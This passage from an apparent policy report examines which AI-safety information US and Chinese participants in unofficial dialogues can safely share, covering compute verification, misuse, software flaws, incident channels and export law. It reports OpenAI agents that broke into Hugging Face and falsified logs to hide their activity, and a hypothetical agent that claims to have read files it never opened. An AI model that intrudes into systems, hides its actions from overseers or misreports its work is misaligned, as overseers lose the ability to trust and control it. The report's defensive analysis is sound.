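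The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not define how much harm counts as "moderate". They also did not rate benefits, so a standard that only records common knowledge gets a perfect score even though it might not make anyone much safer.

### Why the two analyses disagree about evaluations

Guest and Williams would welcome a technical session on testing for escape. Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, but say this is no reason to avoid them. They distinguish evaluations in sensitive fields, such as cyberattacks, from tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. Unlike Guest and Williams, they make no special allowance for tests of evasive capabilities.

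The disagreement arises partly because Guest and Williams consider what a rival could do with the ability being tested, whereas Bucknall and colleagues also consider how the testing method could help the rival improve its models. They add that anyone trying to build a dangerous capability could use a good quantitative test to measure progress. The two analyses also cover different activities, joint testing and conversation, and only joint testing could involve access to the models themselves.

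Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument about tests of autonomy, because elicitation methods transfer easily between tasks. But their safer alternative, testing for bias and falsehood, does little about the catastrophic risks that Guest and Williams had in mind. Work on making evaluations more reliable is compatible with both analyses and would help with both kinds of risk.

Another obstacle is that neither government has a clear evaluator. According to Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 began to set up a voluntary, classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. An American who works on the classified tests cannot describe them at a Track II meeting, and it is unclear which Chinese institution would adopt a method that the participants agreed on.

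### Checking how much computing power a training run used

Suppose two countries agree that anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must first test it for certain dangers. One country, the host, says that a training run stayed below the limit, and the other sends an inspector. The host wants to prove its claim without showing the inspector the model or the data centre's defences.

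The basic arithmetic is simple. The number of operations is roughly

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *F* is the most operations each can do per second, *u* is the fraction of that maximum they actually reach and *t* is the time in seconds. With invented figures of 10,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days, the run used about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, under a third of the limit. The same chips would need about 290 days to reach it.

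The host could cheat by misdescribing the run, doing undeclared work on the same chips, or hiding more chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to detect each.

To check the description, the host puts its code, data and saved intermediate versions of the model into a small "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have secured. The computers repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that each saved version really leads to the next. A lot of information goes in, but only a verdict comes out, as with the sealed boxes that engineers designed for inspecting warheads. If the host faked a fraction *f* of the stretches, and repeating a fake one always exposes it, the chance of catching the host after *n* checks is

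1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the run were faked, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. But a clever host might design fake data that survives repetition, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

The inspector also needs to know that the host has not swapped the files since the original run. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes that the host's hardware produce a cryptographic commitment during that run, which is a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. If the host later submits different data, its code will not match the original one.

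To catch undeclared work, the inspector can attach sensors that measure something like electric power and compare the readings with what the host declared. Errors in this comparison matter more on larger clusters. If the inspector can estimate total work only to within 10%, the host in this example could hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too few to matter. On a cluster forty times as large, the host could hide enough work to exceed the limit.

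*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about sensors. Kimpson put a current sensor on the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. A program trained only on examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods containing forbidden training, even when Kimpson had disguised it. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording those examples, the program can miss later training without giving any warning. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

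Sensors cannot find undeclared data centres, so Baker and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, staff interviews and satellite images to find them. Because a sensible cheater will target the weakest check, the whole system is only about as good as that check.

Protecting the site takes more work than protecting the model. A sensor next to the chips could contain a hidden transmitter or a part that damages the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host scan every device and keep it off the internet, in addition to the precautions proposed for warhead detectors, such as simple designs and random teardowns. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, which keeps the equipment away from individual chips and servers.

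The inspector does not need to know exactly how much computing power was used either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how special hardware could confirm that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing the total. This would matter to a company that had found a way to train a strong model with little computing power, since the total alone would give competitors a clue.

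### How close this is to working

Verification tools are promising but unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a determined government could get round the technical checks. Building the checks into AI chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building a data centre that both sides had verified.

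A limit on computing power may also be the wrong thing to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that better algorithms keep making small amounts of computing power more useful, and that a developer can split a large run among several innocent-looking sites. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's article on its loss curve put most of its 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, so the limit in this example would not have applied to them. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals like this probably won't be enough.

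Still, some ambitious proposals depend on such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training and tracks AI chips. Negotiators would have to lower the limits as algorithms improved, and each reduction would make verification harder.

The design of these checks is among the best technical topics for a Track II meeting, because most of the material is public and neither side would trust a system that the other had designed in secret. The layout and defences of real data centres are unsuitable for discussion, as are any unpublished flaws in a chip's security. The features that would prove what a chip has done can also protect the data on it, so explaining how to defeat them may reveal how to steal a model.

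### What scientists and companies have agreed or tried

Unofficial dialogues helped put verification on the agenda. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, IDAIS scientists called for independent research on it in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Bucknall and colleagues cite that dialogue as a reason for considering verification. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists also wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. This keeps a company's secrets within its own country, but a foreign government then has to trust the domestic regulator, so verification between countries still matters. In July 2025 IDAIS met in Shanghai, where Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others discussed the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and again urged international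 cooperation.

The Singapore report came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann adopt the idea of "areas of mutual interest" from Bucknall and colleagues, and include some verification methods, risk-management standards and evaluations among them. This suggests agreement between Chinese and Western experts, but it is not an independent check on the earlier ratings, because Mindermann was one of Bucknall's co-authors and Bucknall contributed to the Singapore report.

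Most practical work has taken place among organisations already on good terms. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a piece of code together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration worked, but the participants had little reason to cheat, and Harack doubts that current versions of the technology would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Cooperation can stall even between friendly organisations. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

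Interest in verification is growing in both countries. Dong Ting of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, published an article titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* in August 2026. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to form a verification consortium and build a fully verifiable data centre, though it also wants the United States to extend its lead. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other. Amodo builds verification hardware and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

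Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and want outsiders to try to break the proposed systems. American and Chinese researchers could start with a small cluster training an openly published model, which would leave them very little sensitive information to protect beyond details of the building.

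## Misuse and incidents: the topics most wanted and most sensitive

The American and Chinese governments agree more about criminals and terrorists than about almost anything else in AI. Neither wants a chatbot to help a cult with a pathogen, or a gang to shut down a hospital's computers, and each benefits if the other prevents such attacks. Misuse by non-state actors therefore ranks high both on Xiao's proposed agenda and in Kimmel's poll. But details that are useful for preventing an attack can often help someone carry one out.

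A careless detail about biological weapons does most harm if it spreads beyond the dialogue, in somebody's slides or a published summary. The other delegation may not be the main worry, since both governments already employ people who know more about pathogens than a chatbot does. Cyber misuse is different because both governments also employ hackers, who could use a newly found flaw themselves.

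### What the Brookings and Tsinghua delegations wrote

Members of the Brookings-CISS dialogue published their views on the subject in 2026, in separate essays with no joint text. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, listed seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to small autonomous drones, and three other participants replied. The level of detail is low. The entry on cyberattacks describes many AI agents looking for security holes in parallel, perhaps at a bank or a utility, but doesn't name a specific security hole, model or bank. The part on biology is slightly more specific. It names two classes of design tool as especially risky but doesn't explain how anyone would misuse them.

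Chan made three proposals. The two countries could agree on guidelines for what models should refuse to produce, so that attackers could not switch to the country with laxer rules. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. And they could set up hotlines, in case a criminal disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

The two Chinese authors, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, accepted most of this. Both supported safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Zheng wrote that the aim should be to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors without holding back either country's AI. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American, also endorsed sharing information on dangerous actors and setting basic safety standards.

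They disagreed about whether this would be enough. Zheng thought two countries could not contain a technology that spreads so easily. Nuclear non-proliferation rules rest partly on control of scarce materials, and AI has no real equivalent, so he wanted to extend any understanding through the United Nations. Qi worried that broad restrictions would hurt poorer countries, and argued that the worst dangers come from combinations, such as a biological design tool and a badly supervised laboratory. O'Hanlon doubted that any scheme would work while the major powers were using new technologies against each other. Within a few paragraphs he moved from terrorists to Taiwan, the most contentious subject in the relationship, and ended by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence.

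The agreement is real, but nobody had to concede much to reach it. Hardly anyone would object to "output guardrails" for chemical weapons until somebody specified which outputs to block. Qi proposed a more practical first step, in which each country adopts baseline safeguards in parallel and Track II participants work through scenarios together.

Chan's proposal to share information about attempted misuse is the one that could cause trouble. That information would include "examples of prompts and outputs" and the individuals or groups who might be responsible. A prompt that got one model to help with a toxin may work on another, and the output may be the dangerous instructions themselves. An American company that gave a user's name to Chinese authorities would have no control over what happened next, and the two governments do not agree on who counts as a terrorist. Chan meant this information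 for government agencies and industry groups, which can at least restrict who sees it. A Track II meeting could usefully discuss what misuse reports should leave out, but participants should not exchange the reports themselves.

### Biological misuse

Most policy questions are safe to discuss. Participants can discuss whether to worry more about a novice with a chatbot or a trained biologist with a specialised design tool. They can also discuss the capability thresholds in companies' published safety frameworks, which companies sometimes announce that a model has crossed. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Participants can debate whether that was the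 right response and what the biological equivalent should be.

DNA screening is another good subject. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. O'Hanlon's version focuses on screening people who want to use advanced synthesis tools. Either way, a customer refused in one country can try a supplier in another, so the two countries have reason to compare their rules. They can discuss who should have to screen, who pays for it and what a supplier should do after refusing an order. They should not discuss which suppliers skip the check or which altered sequences the software misses, because that would help someone evade screening.

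Participants can also discuss the safeguards that developers are publicly known to use, such as training models to refuse certain requests, running separate filters over questions and answers, and reserving some abilities for approved scientists. The rules that trigger a particular filter should stay private, as should those for the monitors used in anomaly detection.

Test questions are sensitive even though they look harmless, because a good set shows which steps experts consider hardest. If the questions get into the training data of future models, the test is also no longer a valid measure of those models' abilities. Participants can say what a test covers and how it was checked without revealing any questions. A model's answers are more sensitive than the questions, because a correct answer about how to make a weapon is dangerous whatever the reason for asking.

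One popular proposal is riskier than it sounds. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested in Tech Policy Press that the two countries exchange information on the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons risks, and compared this to Cold War cooperation on monitoring missiles. But the best red-teaming methods may bring out the ability that testers fear, whereas counting missiles by satellite does not help anyone build one. It would be safer to compare how each country organises its testing, such as who does it and who may see the results.

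Gaps in a model's defences are sometimes already public. The same article cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, has published similar tests of DeepSeek's models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The overall scores are worth discussing, and an American who wants to avoid sounding accusatory could start with Concordia's. The prompts that worked are more sensitive. Both developers let anyone download their models and cannot repair the copies people already have, so a prompt that gets past those copies' safeguards will keep working.

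Chemical weapons may be the easiest topic to start with. A Chinese government white paper has sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues but mentions AI risks only in connection with chemical weapons, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter suggests that Beijing may have wanted to draw attention to its leading role in an AI workshop at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban. It also warns against reading a lack of interest into the white paper's leaving AI out of the other sections, since Chinese agencies have mentioned AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

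### Fixed and unfixed software flaws

How safe it is to discuss a software flaw depends mostly on whether anyone can still exploit it. Normally, whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maintainers, who publish a fix for users to install. Before the fix exists, even saying that a named product has a serious flaw shows attackers where to look. The danger continues after the fix is published, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and many users take months to install it. The best examples for a dialogue are old flaws that nearly all users have patched.

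Publicising a flaw can also cause a dispute. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. She wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. A private warning would be less embarrassing than a public one, but it could also give a foreign intelligence service a flaw it could exploit. Participants could discuss whether the developer should always be told first, and how long it should have to fix the problem before anyone tells a government.

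The former officials in Kimmel's poll were fairly optimistic about using AI to repair open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. The idea is attractive because companies and governments in both countries run much of the same code, so every repair helps both. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the volunteers who maintain this code have lacked security tools that only organisations with large budgets could afford. AI also makes the work much faster. According to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, OpenAI says that testing a program with unexpected inputs can now take a day, and comparing several versions of it can take days instead of weeks or months.

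The existing programmes are American, though. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defence, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none of the organisations was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. IFP proposes that the US government secure commitments from American companies to find and fix flaws in open-source code, with no role for China.

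A joint programme would also have to settle who sees the flaws before anyone fixes them. In a steady state, the average number of known but unfixed flaws is

*L* = *λ* × *W*

where *λ* is the number that searchers report each week and *W* is the average number of weeks a repair takes. With invented figures of 50 flaws a week and six weeks per repair, about 300 would be open to attack at any time. If the two governments shared a list, hackers on both sides might get all 300. Better AI searching raises *λ*, so the list gets longer unless repairs speed up too. Techzine adds that some models report flaws that aren't there, which wastes the maintainers' time.

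The two countries could get most of the benefit without a shared list. Each could use its own models to search for flaws and report them directly to the maintainers, who would tell nobody else until they had a fix. A Track II group could draft the reporting format and later count the published repairs. Neither side could check that the other was reporting everything it found, but they can't check that now either.

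### What the cryptography statement revealed

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can simply patch them. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

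Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two targets, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so naming the targets put nobody at immediate risk. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on, and the only remedy is to replace it throughout the internet. The two companies had expected moving their own systems to newer standards to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

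Even this cautious announcement revealed that a strong model can find such weaknesses, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to search for them. Two companies succeeded separately, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. Foreign governments also learned something about what both companies' unreleased models can do.

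A careful reader can also infer roughly where the weaknesses are. The statement excludes the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, from the affected methods and recommends switching to them. Those standards replace the methods that let strangers agree on a secret key or check a digital signature, but leave ordinary ciphers such as AES in place. At least some of the weaknesses are therefore probably in the older methods for keys and signatures, though the companies have not confirmed this.

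Official statements also left room for interpretation. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" on 2 December, but in a joint statement that day, it and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin depends on one of the older signature methods, and the companies did not say whether it was affected. Its price still rose briefly on the day of the companies' statement, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, before losing the gain.

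The announcement was still reasonable, mainly because defenders can act on it without knowing the details. They have to switch to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak, whereas an attacker needs to know much more. The government notices had also revealed the discoveries three days earlier. The main reason does not apply to most unfixed software flaws, because until there is a fix, users may need to know what is wrong to protect themselves.

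The NSA asked both companies to suspend the research, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied, in effect, that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

At a Track II meeting, an employee of either company could repeat the statement and discuss how banks and hospitals should manage the switch, which Chinese institutions may have to make too. The employee should not respond to guesses about which algorithms are weak, because truthfully ruling out a few would soon reveal the answer. Chinese participants may also point out that the US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did and could use them to read other countries' messages. An American could not refute that with public information.

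### A standing dialogue for AI incidents

One country's AI accident can look like an attack to another. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act as AI systems become more autonomous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how Washington would have convinced Beijing it was an accident if agents had got into sensitive Chinese systems instead.

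The channel that the two governments agreed on in September is meant for such cases, but they have not published a definition of an "incident". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing official body with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's rules;
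3. establishing procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. The model for this arrangement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese defence officials meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft operating near each other. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

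The maritime agreement has a mixed record. It did not prevent an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter from colliding near Hainan in 2001, and China cancelled the meetings for a time after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after the collision, and that calls on the separate defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. For these reasons, they recommended putting an AI channel in civilian agencies, such as the State Department and China's foreign ministry, with support from technical staff. The later proposal for a standing dialogue gives the military a larger role, which covers more kinds of accident but may make the arrangement easier to disrupt.

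The maritime comparison is also imperfect because both crews know when two ships nearly collide, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its agents have escaped. Warning the other country would therefore tell it something new. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

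Some triggers are easier to agree on than others. The forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a framework in which three events would trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Loss of control is the strongest case, because a foreign network operator can block runaway agents only if someone warns it. Stolen weights are a harder case, because telling Beijing that a criminal group has an American model's weights might help contain them but might also send Chinese intelligence looking for a copy. A warning that a model has helped someone make a weapon also reveals that the model can do so.

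### What an incident report should contain

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI companies, distinguishes informal information sharing from incident reporting, in which a specific event prompts a formal notice to an authority. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" for the channel they propose because it would be voluntary. They would limit the channel to factual, technical information about events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude intelligence and arguments about blame.

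The European Union's code of practice for AI companies is a useful starting point for deciding what an incident report should contain. Reports under the code cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective steps, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). Companies have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Even two days is far too slow for agents that are still spreading, so a first notice would have to go out with most of these details missing.

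| Information | What the other side can do with it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| When it began, what it affects and whether it is continuing | Find the damage | Official channel, at once |
| Signs of the activity, such as the network addresses the agents use | Block it | Official channel, at once |
| Steps the developer is taking, and when they should work | Check whether the activity stops as promised | Official channel, at once |
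| The model's role, such as "an agent that was being tested" | Judge whether it could happen again | Official channel, in general terms |
| Root cause | Prevent a repeat | Official review afterwards, then publication where possible |
| Prompts, test scores and details of the developer's defences | Very little during the emergency | The developer and its own government |

The promised stop time is useful because the other side can check it. If Washington says that the agents will stop at 14:00 and they do, Beijing has some evidence that the Americans have the problem under control and are telling the truth about it. Stopping on time is weak evidence that the incident was an accident, since an attacker can also stop on schedule.

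No information about a live incident belongs in a Track II meeting, because participants may not have permission to share it. They can instead help design the system for reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that designers of any such system have to make, including who submits and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is submitted. Participants can discuss all of these using published incidents as examples.

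Participants can also rehearse with an invented incident, as Qi's suggestion of joint scenarios would allow. The organisers could describe a fictional agent no more capable than released models and ask each side to fill in the first notice within an hour. Some participants would probably find that they needed information their country had no procedure for collecting.

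## Rules for handling sensitive information before, during and after a meeting

Participants' promises of discretion do not override the law. An American engineer and a Chinese professor each answer to their own government however much they trust each other, and the engineer also answers to an employer. Organisers need to know these limits before they add their own rules.

### Limits that participants cannot waive

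Only the government that classified a piece of information can release it, even after a leak. Former officials, whose careers make them worth inviting, are no freer to discuss it than serving ones. If a newspaper prints a secret document, a professor can discuss the article, but a former official who confirms that the document is accurate may be disclosing a secret, and the fact that it was already published is a poor defence.

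American export controls apply to conversations as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts "technology", which in its rules means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an American who tells a foreign person about such technology has released it, whether they are in the United States or abroad, so moving the conversation to Singapore doesn't avoid the rules. If they are in the United States, the release is a "deemed export" to the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

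Opinions about risk or regulation are not technology, so the controls don't apply to most Track II conversation. Published information is also exempt. The government's online text of that exemption, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, lists libraries, open websites and conferences "generally accessible to the interested public". An invitation-only meeting does not fit this description, so a researcher who describes a new method to thirty guests has not published it. If the employer agrees, the researcher can put the paper on an open website first and discuss it afterwards.

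Another exemption covers fundamental research, meaning science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption can still apply if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information. But once a company decides to keep a result private, the export rules can apply to that result. A university scientist and a company scientist with the same unpublished finding may therefore be in different legal positions.

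A narrower exemption covers groups drafting technical standards they intend to publish, but only for less sensitive technology. Even when no exemption applies, the speaker may not need a licence. BIS stresses that this depends on other parts of the regulations. A lawyer has to apply those parts to the particular information and listener.

The answer can also change quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because the department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.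 The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

For those few weeks, an American who let a Chinese guest try Mythos on a laptop might have needed a licence. The department's authority to require one is open to dispute, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over it, but dialogue participants won't want to become the test case. Organisers should check the rules again in the week of the meeting, when they may also find that a control has been removed. On 19 November, BIS abolished its export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

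Chinese participants are also limited by the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in February 2024, with effect from 1 May. Article 2 (Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024) defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that authorities have designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The revision kept this definition, which WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) describes as broad. Because secrecy depends partly on official designation, a foreigner can't tell from the subject alone whether a question is safe to ask.

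The revised law also mentions "work secrets", which are not state secrets but still need protection. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define them. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the rules on work secrets mainly concern government agencies and related bodies, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep such secrets. It is unclear how far these rules apply to the public universities and institutes that employ many Chinese participants.

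The two countries' laws make different subjects risky. An American from an AI company has to be most careful about technical methods, while a Chinese participant close to government has to be careful about what officials are thinking. The question "What does your ministry make of this proposal?" sounds to an American like small talk about policy, but it may cause a Chinese colleague as much trouble as a question about training data would cause the American.

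Employees need their employer's permission to share its confidential information, and that permission does not replace an export licence. When rival companies attend, competition law limits what they may tell each other or agree on, such as prices, customers and launch dates. An understanding between two labs to delay their next models might need a lawyer's approval even if it might be good for safety. Their staff run less legal risk when they discuss what governments should require of everyone.

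### Before the meeting

The surest way to stop a participant from revealing a secret is to invite someone who doesn't know it. A company's policy researcher can discuss most governance questions as well as the engineer who ran the last training run, but can't describe the run. This doesn't work for technical sessions, so Guest and colleagues advise choosing people who are likely to follow guidelines against sharing technical specifics. They also want participants to understand that some of the people they meet have little influence over their own institutions. This is mainly meant to protect trust, but it should also discourage people from asking a participant for things that only the participant's employer could grant.

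A written agenda lets lawyers check what participants plan to discuss. It should list specific questions, since a heading such as "evaluations" covers both harmless and dangerous conversations. It should not dwell on one danger, because emphasis can reveal capabilities. Anyone presenting a paper should send it in advance to their employer and, if necessary, to an export-control lawyer. The organisers then circulate the cleared version and ask speakers to stick to it.

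Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the US government work closely with AI developers so that talks do not accidentally reveal intellectual property or national security information. Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, was writing about official talks, but unofficial talks could use the same kind of review. The proposal comes with a warning that companies have their own interests. A developer may call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing, and an outside reviewer would find it hard to tell the difference.

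Guest and colleagues also warn that a government may see an unofficial dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. Briefing officials before the meeting makes this less likely, and the officials can mention any recent change in the rules. If they want to put subjects off limits, a broad category such as "anything about unreleased models" gives away less than a short list of forbidden subjects, which shows every participant where the secrets are.

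Participants can also reduce the risk of breaking export rules by bringing a laptop that holds only the papers for the meeting. The rules exempt technical files that the owner protects with approved end-to-end encryption, unless the owner intentionally stores them in certain countries, including China. An engineer who takes a work laptop to Beijing may therefore lose an exemption that would have applied in Geneva.

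### One finding at five levels of detail

Whoever clears a paper has to decide how much detail to leave in. As an example with a deliberately harmless finding, suppose a developer sells an AI agent that reads documents and writes reports about them. The developer's researchers notice that the agent sometimes claims to have read a file it never opened.

| Level | What the researcher could say | Who could hear it |
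|---|---|---|
| 1. The failure occurs | Agents sometimes claim to have read files they did not open | Anyone, including readers of a public summary |
| 2. When it occurs | It is more common when a task involves many files | Everyone at the meeting |
| 3. How often | It happened in 12 of 300 long tasks, with a model already on sale | Everyone at the meeting, once the employer has cleared the figure |
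| 4. How to find and reduce it | How the developer detects false claims, and how it changed the training to prevent them | Outside auditors under contract; the meeting only after publication |
| 5. Full method and data | The code, the agent's records and the new training examples | The developer's own staff who need it, and its government's testers under an agreement |

Sharing information up to level 2 provides most of the safety benefit that a conversation can. A Chinese developer that hears that agents skip files in long tasks can look for the problem in its own product the next day. The exact figure at level 3 adds little. With only 300 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, so "fewer than one in ten" would be nearly as useful in the discussion. If the model were unreleased, even the length of the tasks would hint at how much work it can do on its own.

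Level 4 combines a check on the agent's reports with a change in its training, and a careful reviewer would separate them. The check compares the agent's claims with a log of the files it opened, which is an obvious idea, so mentioning it does little harm. The change in training is more sensitive because it makes the agent more reliable, and therefore more useful to customers and to armies. But withholding it leaves the Chinese developer to find its own remedy while its customers go on trusting false reports.

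Moving level 4 information into a small breakout group of engineers makes a leak to the press less likely, but it also gives the information to the people best able to use it. A smaller group is safer only if it excludes those people.

For other findings, far fewer levels of the table are safe to share. If the finding were a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and the method still worked, even level 2 would reveal too much. In the bird flu dispute, readers could learn from the conclusion alone that such a virus was possible.

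### During the meeting

Under a public-sources rule, anyone who states a fact about an AI system must be able to say where it is published. The rule is easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce, since any participant can ask for the source. But it leaves a gap, because confirming a published claim also discloses information. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's. Clark could decide to make that comparison, but an employee who nods when someone asks about it discloses the same thing without having decided to. The rule should therefore cover confirming or denying public claims, as well as making new ones.

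A moderator enforces the rule, and needs enough technical knowledge to notice when a casual remark would save a competitor months of work. It is better to step in before anyone answers a question, for example by saying, "That's about unreleased systems, so let's move on," because cutting off an answer shows everyone that the last sentence was important. Someone with that knowledge probably has ties to a developer or a government, so the other side may distrust their interruptions. Two moderators, one from each country, would help, as would a single moderator from a third country whom both sides trust.

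Participants also need set replies to probing questions. If an engineer laughs off a question when the answer is no and declines to comment only when it is yes, both responses reveal the answer. American intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem since the 1970s by refusing to confirm or deny certain things. A company employee can say, "I don't discuss unreleased models, whatever the question," but has to say it every time, even when the true answer is uninteresting. People are bad at this, especially with friends, so it is worth practising before the trip.

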